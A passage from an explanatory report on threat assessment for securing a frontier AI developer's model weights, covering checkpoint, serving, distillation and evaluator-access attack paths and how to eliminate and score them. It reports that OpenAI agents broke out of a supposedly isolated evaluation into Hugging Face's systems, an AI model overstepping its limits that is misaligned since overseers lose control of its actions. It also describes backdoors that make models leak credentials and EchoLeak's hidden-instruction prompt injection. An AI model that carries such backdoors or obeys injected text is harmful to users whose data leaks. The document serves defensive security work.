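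The developer's own checkpoints create the same danger if its training code saves them in such a format. Anyone who can overwrite one checkpoint then only has to wait for a hardware fault to make the job restart and load the file. The attacker's program then runs inside the training cluster, with the exemption that lets the job read checkpoints unattended.

### Drives and tapes

The 8-bit weights fit on a single pocket-sized drive, but they are hard to steal from an object store. Object stores usually spread each file over many drives, so one drive holds only fragments of many files, and encryption makes those fragments useless without the key. Servers that keep the complete weights on a local disk are a better target. Frequent hardware failures also help a thief, because technicians routinely carry out failed parts and a working drive looks the same as a broken one.

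**C4** is the theft of backup tapes. A modern cartridge can hold a complete 14 TB checkpoint, and companies often store tapes off-site so that a fire can't destroy both the original and the backup. The thief could be a driver, an employee of the storage company or a burglar. They need to know which tape to take and have a machine that can read it, as well as the key if the tape is encrypted. The theft would not trigger the developer's traffic limits or appear in its access logs, and staff might discover the loss only at the next stock check or when they need the backup.

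### Tampering with a checkpoint

An attacker who can write to the store may alter the model instead of stealing it. A checksum exposes the change only if the attacker can't also replace the defender's record of the original checksum. A digital signature makes this kind of substitution harder. The training system signs the file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is exactly the one the key holder signed. The signature doesn't show that the file was sound when it was signed, or that nobody else had the secret key.

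A record of origin shows which job produced the file, from which earlier checkpoint, and with which code and data. Investigators can use it to identify where an alteration could have happened and which earlier version they can restore. Like the signature, the record is only as reliable as the system that writes it.

Help Net Security also summarises joint guidance in which Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA advise companies to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Tests cover only the inputs that testers try, so they can miss a backdoor that a different input triggers. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials.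 They believe almost none of the checks companies run today would detect the backdoor.

Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Their attack, BadEngram, targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned, so the figure may not apply to other models.

Both groups worked on models that anyone can download and edit. They showed what an attacker could do with write access to a private checkpoint, but gave no evidence about how hard it is to get that access. If changing the same share of the weights were enough for the example developer's model, the attacker would have to change 200 million weights, or 400 MB at 16 bits each.

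The example developer can't check its weights against a publisher's signature, as a company that downloads an open-weight model can, so its record has to begin with the training job. The engineers want the job to sign every checkpoint as it writes it and, when it restarts, to reject any file without a valid signature. If the job didn't check signatures on restart, an attacker could edit a checkpoint and wait for a fault to make the job resume from it. Every later checkpoint would then have a valid signature but derive from the altered one, though further training might weaken the change. If each checkpoint's record includes the checksum of the file the job actually resumed from, the engineers can still find where the altered file entered the run, because that checksum matches no signed checkpoint.

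An attacker who controls the training job can make it sign any checkpoint they choose. Engineers could check for tampering by rerunning a short stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint and comparing the results. But parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order, so the results may differ slightly even without tampering, and a small edit could go undetected.

Compression also creates a gap, because an 8-bit version is a new file with a new checksum, and the signature on the 16-bit original doesn't cover it. The new file needs its own signature and a record of the program that made it, so that someone can repeat the conversion. Testing the model's behaviour is also a poor substitute here, because a change in behaviour doesn't prove that anyone attacked the file. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing or merging a model can weaken its built-in protections while its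 performance on tasks stays intact.

### The entries for C1 to C4

The engineers add the four candidates to their list. The attacker classes are their own judgement.

| Candidate | Starting position; weakest class | Conditions it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: stolen researcher credential | Outsider; OC2 | One researcher's account can read a complete copy; a stolen session works; a route out exists | Real attacks on other companies, with other targets |
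| C2: insider copies the weights | Insider; OC3 | One researcher can read a complete copy alone; the researcher can send it or carry it out | A real insider case at an AI developer, involving documents |
| C3: malicious code in a checkpoint file | Outsider, or an insider who can write to the store; OC2 | The file format can run code; the job that loads the file can read or change real checkpoints; for theft, the code can send data out | Real malicious model files; the sequence inside the cluster is the engineers' own |
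| C4: theft of backup tapes | Supplier or outsider; OC3 | The developer keeps model backups on tape; the thief can reach them; the data is readable without a key, or the thief has the key | The engineers' own judgement |

Any of the 40 researchers can read a complete checkpoint on their own, so the developer's permissions already meet the condition that C1 and C2 share. For C3 and C4, the engineers first have to ask the training team which file format it uses and the storage team whether it writes any backups to tape.

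## Attack paths through serving infrastructure

The developer can keep its stored weights encrypted, but its servers have to decrypt them before answering customers. Readable copies of the model therefore sit in the memory of machines that also process text from strangers, both at the developer's own data centre and at the partner cloud.

### The path of a request

A customer's program sends a question to the gateway, which checks the customer's key, enforces the rate limit and filters forbidden content. A scheduler groups the question with others and assigns the group to a server. There, the inference software (the program that runs the model) splits the text into tokens and passes them to the accelerators. The accelerators read the weights from their memory for every token they produce. The finished answer returns through the gateway, which can filter and log it.

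At 8 bits per parameter, the example developer's weights take up 1 TB. They would need at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, so an attacker who reads the memory of one accelerator gets only a fraction of the model. The inference software is a better target because it loads the weights onto all the accelerators.

The table shows where in the serving infrastructure someone could read the weights. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while it is being processed.

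| Location of the weights | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Server's disk | Encrypted, if the developer encrypts the disk | The same |
| Main memory, during loading | Readable | Encrypted |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Readable by the accelerator; hardware blocks access from outside |
| Links between accelerators | Readable | Encrypted on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips |

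The gateway and the scheduler never hold the weights. An intruder there can read customers' conversations but has to get further in to steal the model.

To steal the weights, an attacker has to reach one of the places in the table where they are readable. An attacker can copy the model's abilities using only its answers, and may be able to disrupt the service just by sending requests that need a lot of compute.

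### Taking the weights from a running server

**S1** is a flaw in the inference server. The server has to process whatever customers send, and a bug may let a specially crafted request run commands.

1. The attacker opens an ordinary account, or gets into the internal network that connects the inference servers.
2. They send a request that triggers the flaw, and their code starts running with the inference software's permissions.
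3. The code copies the weights from memory. It doesn't need a key, because the software has already decrypted them.
4. It sends the copy out in pieces, subject to any limit on outgoing data.

The engineers base their assessment of S1 on RAND's expert estimates for flaws in machine-learning software. A related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, exposed users' data. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered the flaw in early 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An outside attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that, when Copilot processed them, made it leak private data to an external server where the attacker could collect it. Because EchoLeak worked by giving the model instructions rather than by running code on an inference server, it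 is better evidence for the exposure of customers' data than for the theft of weights.

Attackers can also get in below the inference software, through the servers' management processors, which can change start-up settings and install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these processors, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that give full remote access. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so wiping a server after a break-in may not remove the intruder.

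IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 security experts, warns that thieves could send weights out through management networks or covert channels as well as the main network. If the example developer measures outgoing data only on its main network, its daily cap won't slow a thief who uses the management network.

### How confidential computing works

Suppose the example developer turned on confidential computing at the partner cloud. Loading the model would then take five steps:

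1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the partner's administrators and operating system never have.
2. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The developer checks attestations from the processor and the accelerators. If they are valid, it releases the key to the weights.
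4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.
5. The accelerators decrypt them again and start answering requests.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways of making the transfer in step four. In the older one, the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a part of memory that anyone on the server can read, and the accelerator collects it from there. The newer one encrypts the link, so the data doesn't have to pass through that memory, but both the processor and the accelerator must support it.

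*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected the entire time they are on the processor, on the links and in accelerator memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data in accelerator memory must be unencrypted while the chip works on them. So the protection there depends on hardware that refuses outside requests, and on the manufacturer having built that hardware correctly.

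Confidential computing would still make it much harder for the partner's administrators to read the weights. The rented servers don't use it yet, so the developer relies entirely on those administrators' honesty and competence.

It would do little against S1, because the attacker's code would run inside the protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that compromising that machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. Thiergart and colleagues add that current products can't prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

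### Physical attacks on protected servers

The threat model of confidential computing excludes some physical attacks but not others. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's covers an attacker who has physical access to the server, intercepts traffic between processor and accelerator, or removes an accelerator. It excludes opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It also inherits the processor makers' assumptions, which exclude a much cheaper attack.

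In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attack exploits the way the processors encrypt memory. The encrypted value C depends only on the key K, the memory address A and the data P:

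C = E(K, A, P)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. An observer can therefore recognise repeated data without being able to read it. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, choosing them based on a secret number generated for that signature. Chuang and colleagues matched encrypted values to work out which entries the processor had used, and so learned the number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature.

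With that key, they could sign false attestations on any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that appeared fully protected but had no protection. Such a server would pass the developer's check in step three and receive the key to the weights.

The processor makers don't plan to defend against this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announce no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. In their view, users have to make sure they can trust their cloud company, which is the problem the example developer hoped to solve.

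*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so an attacker may not need physical access to the server. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. They demonstrated this on one processor family, so the result doesn't show that newer ones have the same weakness.

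NVIDIA's accelerators are hard to check independently because the company keeps most of the design secret. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, intercepted messages and partly open software, and could test only one H100 at a time. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

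**S3** is physical access to servers at the partner cloud. On the current servers, a technician could install malicious firmware during a repair and copy the weights from memory once the server has loaded them. If the developer turned on confidential computing, the technician could try this instead:

1. Fit a recording device to a server of the right type, in the data centre or at home.
2. Extract its attestation key.
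3. Use a false attestation to obtain the key to the weights.
4. Decrypt the partner's stored copy.

A hobbyist can afford the parts, which cost under $1,000, but doesn't have access to the partner's storage or to the channel through which the developer releases its keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked blockchain services and applications that host AI software, and didn't try to steal a frontier model.

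### Copying abilities through the API

**S2** is distillation through the API. The attacker trains a copy on the model's answers and doesn't need to break in, because the service is designed to answer questions.

Let yₜ be the token that the original model produced at position t, and q(yₜ) the probability that the copy gives to the same token. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss L:

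L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ)

L falls as the copy gives higher probabilities to the original's words. If the API also returns the original's probabilities p(v) for every possible token v, the copy can learn from those as well:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

Each position now shows alternative words and the probabilities the original model assigned them, so the attacker learns more from each answer.

In an illustrative campaign, the attacker collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, the 10 billion tokens cost $100,000. They take up about 40 GB and leave as ordinary answers to customers. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, that is 100 questions per account per day, fewer than many honest businesses would send.

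The copy is imperfect because answers contain much less information than weights. Many models could give the same 10 million answers and still answer the next question differently. The copy learns little about subjects the attacker didn't ask about, and it may be too small to reproduce what the original can do. The example developer's model learned from 20 trillion tokens in pre-training, 2,000 times as many as the campaign collects, so the attacker needs a capable model to start from. A competitor may accept these limits if it wants only one valuable ability, such as programming.

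The public evidence for such campaigns comes mainly from the companies that say they were targets. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft refers to cases that Anthropic flagged. A developer can see which accounts sent the requests, but it usually can't see how a competitor trained its model, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Such reports are therefore stronger evidence of suspicious use than of how much a rival gained from it.

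### Recovering part of the model

In **S4**, an attacker uses token probabilities to calculate some of the model's own weights, unlike distillation, which trains a new model to behave like the original.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W. The result, z, contains one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

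The model then turns the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the score minus a constant that is the same for every token. The attacker subtracts one token's log probability from all the others, which removes the constant and leaves the differences between the scores.

Suppose the attacker collects complete sets of scores for n different questions, with n larger than d, and puts them side by side in a matrix Z:

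Z = W × H

H contains the internal numbers for all n questions. Z has V rows and n columns, but every column is a combination of the d columns of W, so at most d columns of Z can be linearly independent. Counting the independent columns therefore reveals d, which the developer may have kept secret. Standard linear algebra then recovers W, except for an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns. The same approach works with differences between scores, though the details change.

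Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an outsider could steal part of a production language model. If the example developer's model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 16,000 internal numbers, the stolen part, W, would contain 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. A thief can't run a model with 0.3% of its weights, so S4 would only expose a design detail and perhaps help with other attacks.

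S4 fails if the API returns only text. If the API returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the attacker has to find a way to obtain the rest, which takes more requests.

### Altering or disabling the service

An attacker who has taken over an inference server through S1 can steal the weights, and can also change the server's answers by editing the weights in memory or the developer's standing instructions to the model. The checksum won't reveal an edit in memory, because the server checks the weight file only when loading it.

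Attackers may also be able to corrupt accelerator memory without controlling the inference software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which this kind of attack on graphics processors greatly reduced a model's accuracy. The attacker's program has to run on the same hardware as the model, which is more likely on accelerators that a cloud company shares between customers than on machines reserved for one model.

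A decline in accuracy doesn't prove an attack. Guo and Tomlinson also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip makes arithmetic errors without reporting a fault. An investigator would have to run the same questions on other hardware to find out whether the fault is in the chip or the file.

An attacker can disable the service by sending requests that need unusually heavy computation. Confidential computing doesn't prevent outages, since whoever controls the host can switch the server off. The managers have already decided they can tolerate a few hours without service, so the engineers don't create a separate candidate for this.

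### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and some tests need more access than customers get. Developers can't always refuse it, because those that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safety measures.

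Hurel and colleagues' study of the security risks of evaluator access, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, had contributions from 39 experts and support from Google. It distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box evaluators see little more than the model's answers, grey-box evaluators may also see token probabilities or fine-tune the model, and white-box evaluators can inspect the weights.

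Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with different attacks. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. Four kinds of access and four of the risks matter most for the example developer:

| Kind of access | Model theft, including distillation | Altering the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
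| Questions and answers | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Serving hardware and software | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. The medium rating for theft through serving hardware and software looks too low for the example developer. That cell of the matrix lists only side-channel attacks, but anyone with full control of an ordinary inference server can copy the weights directly. The theft column also combines stealing the weights with copying some of the model's abilities through distillation, which the developer treats as separate losses.

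Evaluator access affects all four attacks. Evaluators may send thousands of systematic questions, so their normal work can look like S2. Grey-box access may provide the token probabilities that S4 requires, even if ordinary customers never see them. An evaluator with an account on the inference servers is closer to being able to carry out S1. Evaluators who host the model themselves create another site with the weakness that S3 exploits.

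An honest evaluator can still lose the model weights or credentials that a developer gives it. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, was later available to anyone on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Attackers can also steal credentials through a trusted outside product. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to copy large amounts of its customers' data. A thief with an evaluator's credentials might be able to use a version of the model without safeguards, which could be dangerous even if the thief never obtains the weights.

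The managers' list of attackers doesn't mention evaluators. The engineers add them as another starting position, together with anyone who steals their credentials.

### The entries for S1 to S4

The engineers again assigned the attacker classes using their own judgement. They put S2 at OC3 because the illustrative campaign would cost ten times an OC2 attacker's budget.

| Candidate | Starting position; weakest class | Conditions it needs | Evidence |
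|---|---|---|---|
| S1: flaw in the inference server | Paying API user, outsider or evaluator; OC2 | The software has a flaw that the attacker can reach; the server can read the weights; for theft, a route out exists | Expert estimates; a real flaw in a related kind of product |
| S2: distillation through the API | Paying API user or evaluator; OC3 | The attacker can collect enough answers unnoticed, and has a capable model and the computing power to train it | Developers' own accounts |
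| S3: physical access at the partner cloud | Supplier; OC3 | The partner's servers decrypt the weights; the attacker can tamper with a server, or forge an attestation and reach the encrypted copy | Researchers' exercises on other targets |
| S4: recovery of part of the model | Paying API user or evaluator; OC2 | The attacker can obtain enough token probabilities | A researchers' exercise on a production model |

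## Eliminating attacks that do not apply

The example developer's engineers have described ten attack paths in detail: D1 and D2 against training data, C1 to C4 against stored weights, and S1 to S4 against the serving infrastructure. Every path they keep will need a risk score and perhaps a countermeasure, so under TARA they first remove the attacks that can't work on their system. Removing an attack that can happen is a worse mistake than keeping one that can't, which only wastes a few hours. The removed attack gets no score and no defence, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

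### Missing prerequisites and assumed defences

Wynn and colleagues accept two reasons for eliminating an attack, a missing prerequisite or an assumption about the defences already in place. Guessing passwords by brute force, for example, works only if some passwords are weak. As for defences, the US defence department's accreditation process verified that its systems had the required controls, including settings hardened according to official guides. Wynn and colleagues let analysts drop certain attacks on systems hardened this way.

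An assumed defence is a weaker reason to eliminate an attack than the absence of its target. An attacker can't break into a database that doesn't exist, but hardened settings can contain mistakes, and an administrator can loosen them after the assessment. Wynn and colleagues cite an Air Force advisory board's view that no security measure is foolproof against all threats. At a later stage of their method, analysts treat existing defences more cautiously. When choosing countermeasures, they check whether the defences already in place are sufficient. But if they have already eliminated an attack because of a defence, they won't check that defence against it.

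It can be hard to tell whether an attack is ruled out by a missing prerequisite or by a defence. If weak passwords are absent because the company enforces a password rule, the rule is a defence, and someone still has to check that it covers every account, including forgotten accounts and those that programs use.

Current guidance on AI also assumes that some defences are already in place. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for a set of security controls, assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. This is reasonable because the planned controls are meant to add to the standard ones. But a developer that hasn't implemented the standard controls would have gaps that the additional controls aren't designed to fill.

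### MITRE's 25 attack patterns

In their worked example, Wynn and colleagues checked 25 attack patterns from CAPEC, MITRE's public catalogue, against a network switch and a voice gateway. They eliminated seven and kept the other 18 in the threat matrix for at least one device. The 18 patterns take up 17 rows because two related attacks on web requests share a row.

| Result | Patterns | Examples |
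|---|---|---|
| Stay for both devices | 11 | Malicious software download; buffer overflow; brute force |
| Stay for the switch only | 5 | Intercepting or changing web cookies |
| Stay for the gateway only | 2 | Extracting data embedded in software given to users |
| Drop out for both | 7 | XQuery injection; SQL injection; subverting code signing; forced integer overflow; predicting session credentials; two ways of disguising input with special characters |

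When patterns are eliminated separately for each device, the switch loses nine and the gateway loses 12. An analyst who made a single decision about each attack for the whole system would either keep attacks for a device they can't affect or drop attacks that could affect the other device. The example developer has the same problem with its two sites, since an attack that can't work in its own data centre may still work at the partner cloud. Elimination also depends on the asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework similarly describes the security needed to protect a specified insight against a specified class of attacker.

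Wynn and colleagues used the available product documentation to judge whether each attack was plausible. Documentation should show whether a device has a database, which SQL injection requires. It is less convincing as evidence about forced integer overflow, in which an attacker makes a program calculate a number too large for the space reserved for it. Manuals rarely state whether the code guards against this, so an analyst would normally need to inspect the code or test the device.

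An attack can also be inapplicable because the system lacks a defence. For example, an attack that subverts code signing has no target on a device that never checks signatures. An analyst could correctly eliminate the attack, but a device that doesn't check signatures would accept malicious software more easily than one that does.

### Attacks beyond the attacker's means

A developer can also eliminate an attack if none of the attackers it has chosen to consider could carry it out. The 2011 version of TARA sorts adversaries into outsiders, insiders, and insiders with physical or administrative access. MITRE's *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA) Training Workshop* (2020) adds the attackers' capabilities and intent to the scope that analysts set before they eliminate any attacks.

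The example developer's engineers eliminate the military takeover in RAND's catalogue because they think only an OC5 operation would attempt one, and the managers have excluded OC5. They eliminate none of the ten detailed paths for this reason, because the scope includes OC4 and they think attackers below OC5 could manage all ten.

The result depends heavily on which attacker the managers choose. If they had stopped at OC2, they could have eliminated C2, S2 and S3 immediately, without any change to the data centre. At the other extreme, Thiergart and colleagues describe a top attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Outsiders can hardly know what such an attacker cannot do, so a developer that plans for OC5 can eliminate very little on this basis.

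RAND used a numerical cut-off in 2024 when it decided which protective measures belonged at which security level. It treated an attack vector as feasible for a class of attacker if its feasibility score was above 1 on the five-point scale. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, covers organised cybercrime and insiders, and proposes controls against 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. The 2024 cut-off doesn't produce that number. Of the original 38 vectors, eight score 1 for every class up to OC3, which leaves:

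38 − 8 = 30 vectors at most

A higher cut-off would leave the same number or fewer. RAND must therefore have revised the scores, the list or the rule, but it doesn't say which in its summary of the report. Higher scores are one plausible explanation, since RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Under the old rule, an increase in one vector's score from 1 to 2 could be enough to give 31.

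The example developer shouldn't ignore an attack just because it is missing from the 31, since the SL3 list is for OC3 attackers and the developer has promised to consider OC4. A low score doesn't mean that an attack is impossible, especially if many attackers try it. RAND advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, for example because they have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

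### Ten decisions

The engineers eliminate an attack path only if someone has shown that a condition it needs is absent. If they don't know whether the condition holds, they keep the path.

For a path with several conditions, they use the AND and OR logic of the attack tree. S3, physical access at the partner cloud, combines both:

S3 = servers decrypt the weights AND (attacker tampers with a server OR (attacker forges an attestation AND reaches the encrypted copy))

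To eliminate S3, the engineers would have to show either that the partner's servers never decrypt the weights or that both routes in the outer brackets are closed. The servers have to decrypt the weights to answer customers. S3 stays, despite the partner manager's argument that the partner is certified, because nobody at the developer has checked whether the certificate covers these servers or tested what a technician could do during a repair. Even a certificate for a named security level wouldn't be enough to eliminate S3, because RAND's experts disagreed widely about its higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The certificate may justify a lower estimate of S3's likelihood.

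**C4**, the theft of backup tapes, does not apply. The storage team's backup program writes only to disks, the purchase records show no tape equipment or archive service, and a search of both sites finds no tapes. The engineers wanted the search because a written policy can't show that no forgotten copy exists. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Eliminating C4 does not rule out theft of the backup disks or any laptop copies, which still fall under RAND's entry for less secure copies.

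**S4**, the recovery of part of the model, also does not apply, because it requires token probabilities and the API returns only text. A setting that let customers adjust how likely the model is to choose particular tokens could reveal the probabilities indirectly, but the engineers confirm that customers can't do this. No outside evaluator currently receives the probabilities either. If the engineers had checked only for a "probabilities" field in the API's answers, they could have missed both of these other sources.

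The remaining paths stay for simpler reasons. D1 stays because nobody knows whether a few hundred poisoned documents would affect a model with one trillion weights, and the engineers don't treat a gap in the research as a missing condition. C3 stays because the training team confirms that its checkpoint format can run code. S1 stays because the current inference software may have a flaw that nobody at the company knows about. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who thinks that anything a determined attacker can reach is already a weakness and that the particular bug hardly matters.

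Eight paths remain. The engineers record every decision, including those to keep a path, so that later readers can see what each was based on. The entries are illustrative.

| Path and decision | Deciding condition | Evidence | Owner | Change that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 stays | The crawler copies pages that strangers can edit | List of crawled sites | Data lead | The developer stops using open web pages |
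| D2 stays | Contractors write questions as well as answers | Supplier's task instructions | Fine-tuning lead | Contractors answer only fixed questions |
| C1 stays | One researcher's account can read a complete copy | Test with an ordinary account | Storage lead | A second-person approval rule passes the same test |
| C2 stays | One researcher can read a complete copy and take it out | The same test; list of exit routes | Research lead | Tests show that nobody can do both alone |
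| C3 stays | Loading a checkpoint can run code | File format in the training code | Training lead | All jobs switch to a format that can't run code |
| C4 eliminated | Backups exist on tape | Backup settings, purchase records, search of both sites | Storage lead | Anyone buys tape equipment or an archive service |
| S1 stays | A server that holds readable weights also processes strangers' text | Diagram of the serving path | Serving lead | The developer separates the two functions |
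| S2 stays | Paying users can collect many answers | Sales terms and rate limits | API lead | Public access ends |
| S3 stays | Someone at the partner can reach readable weights | A certificate; no test | Partner manager | The developer's own inspection closes both routes, or the partner stops running the model |
| S4 eliminated | An outsider can obtain token probabilities | Test requests, API settings, evaluator contracts | API lead | A new feature or evaluator contract provides them |

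Each owner is the person likely to hear of a change first. The storage lead, for instance, will know about a planned purchase of tape drives before the security team does.

The record also keeps people from treating untested claims as facts. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that a company record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. The developer likewise records the partner's certificate as an open question, with the partner manager's name beside it.

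### How elimination can go wrong

Elimination can only shorten the list, so attacks missing from the catalogue stay missing, including the unknown methods that RAND expects states to have. Even known attacks can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. TARA's analysts find candidates partly by searching the system's documentation for keywords linked to types of technology. If the documents don't mention a piece of software, the attacks on it may never come up, and the omission won't be recorded. This can easily happen with a library like LiteLLM, which many companies had installed only because another package needed it.

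Selecting candidates can therefore remove far more attacks than the elimination step does. Wynn and colleagues started with 25 patterns to keep their example small. According to MITRE, CAPEC contained more than 400 patterns by 2020, so a set of 25 would leave out over 93% of the catalogue without giving a reason for any omission. The example developer's engineers record which catalogues they searched, the date and the search terms. Someone else can then repeat the search when the catalogues change, although the record doesn't reveal unknown attacks.

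Analysts may make a different kind of error when they eliminate an attack because a condition it needs is absent, since another attack could create that condition. RAND acknowledges that assessing attack vectors in isolation doesn't capture attackers' ability to string them together creatively. In MITRE's matrix, manipulating configuration files remains a possible attack on both devices. An attacker who can change a device's configuration might switch on a feature that the analysts had assumed was off.

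The engineers can test for this without examining every possible chain by asking, for each eliminated path, whether any remaining path could create the missing condition. With two eliminated paths and eight remaining ones, they have 16 pairs to check. Most of these pairs would be of no use to an attacker. For example, an intruder on an inference server could read the token probabilities needed for S4, but could also take all the weights and so would not need S4.

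In a more useful variation on C1, an attacker steals an API engineer's login instead of a researcher's and might then be able to switch on token probabilities for an account they control. The engineers doing the analysis still leave S4 out, because login theft remains in the analysis and S4 would expose only a small part of the model. They extend C1 to cover API engineers' logins and will reopen S4 if the API's settings change unexpectedly. Checking attacks in pairs won't find a chain that needs three, and ten paths already form 120 possible groups of three.

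It is hardest to show that something can't happen when the claim concerns the model's behaviour. Suppose the engineers want to eliminate an attack because the model never reveals its hidden instructions. They send n randomly chosen requests and see no failure. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the test at the usual 95% confidence:

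p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At ten million requests a day, that would mean 10,000 failures. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for the unusual request that makes the model fail, and a random sample may contain nothing similar.

Developers can make the same mistake about the environment where a model runs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. They did so during a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

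Isolation of this kind is an assumed defence, and an AI agent's good behaviour in earlier tests doesn't confirm that the isolation works. The example developer's engineers therefore won't eliminate an attack just because the agent has never tried to leave its test environment. They require a dated test in which someone uses the agent's account and network connection to try to get out. They repeat the test if anyone changes the agent's tools, permissions or network.

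## Scoring and ranking the attacks that remain

Eight attack paths are left, and the example developer can't pay to close them all at once. TARA's next step gives each path a risk score, so the engineers can decide which to address first and which to postpone or accept. MITRE recommends scoring to shorten a long list, because a team struggles to evaluate more than about 25 attacks in one assessment. The engineers also have to score the remaining entries from the RAND and ATLAS catalogues, but they start with the eight paths they know best. MITRE estimates that a whole assessment takes one person roughly 13 weeks, including one week for scoring.

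### How TARA calculates a score

The assessor rates each attack from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The default list from Wynn and colleagues includes impact, the cost of restoring the system, downtime, the sophistication the attack requires and the likelihood that the victim can identify the attacker. The ratings are weighted and combined into a score between 1 and 5. A high impact rating raises the score, and a high sophistication rating lowers it. Scores of 4.0 and above count as serious risk, scores from 2.5 to 3.9 as moderate, and anything lower as minimal. An organisation may choose its own criteria and weights, but it has to use the same scoring model for every attack, because scores from different models can't be compared.

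Wynn and colleagues describe the calculation as a weighted sum, but their text prints no formula. MITRE's 2020 workshop slides do print one, in which the assessor multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. The weights in that example add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average. The slides don't cover criteria that lower the score, so the formula below is partly a reconstruction:

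score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion. If the criterion raises the score, v is its rating. If it lowers the score, v is 6 minus the rating, so a 5 becomes a 1 and v stays between 1 and 5.

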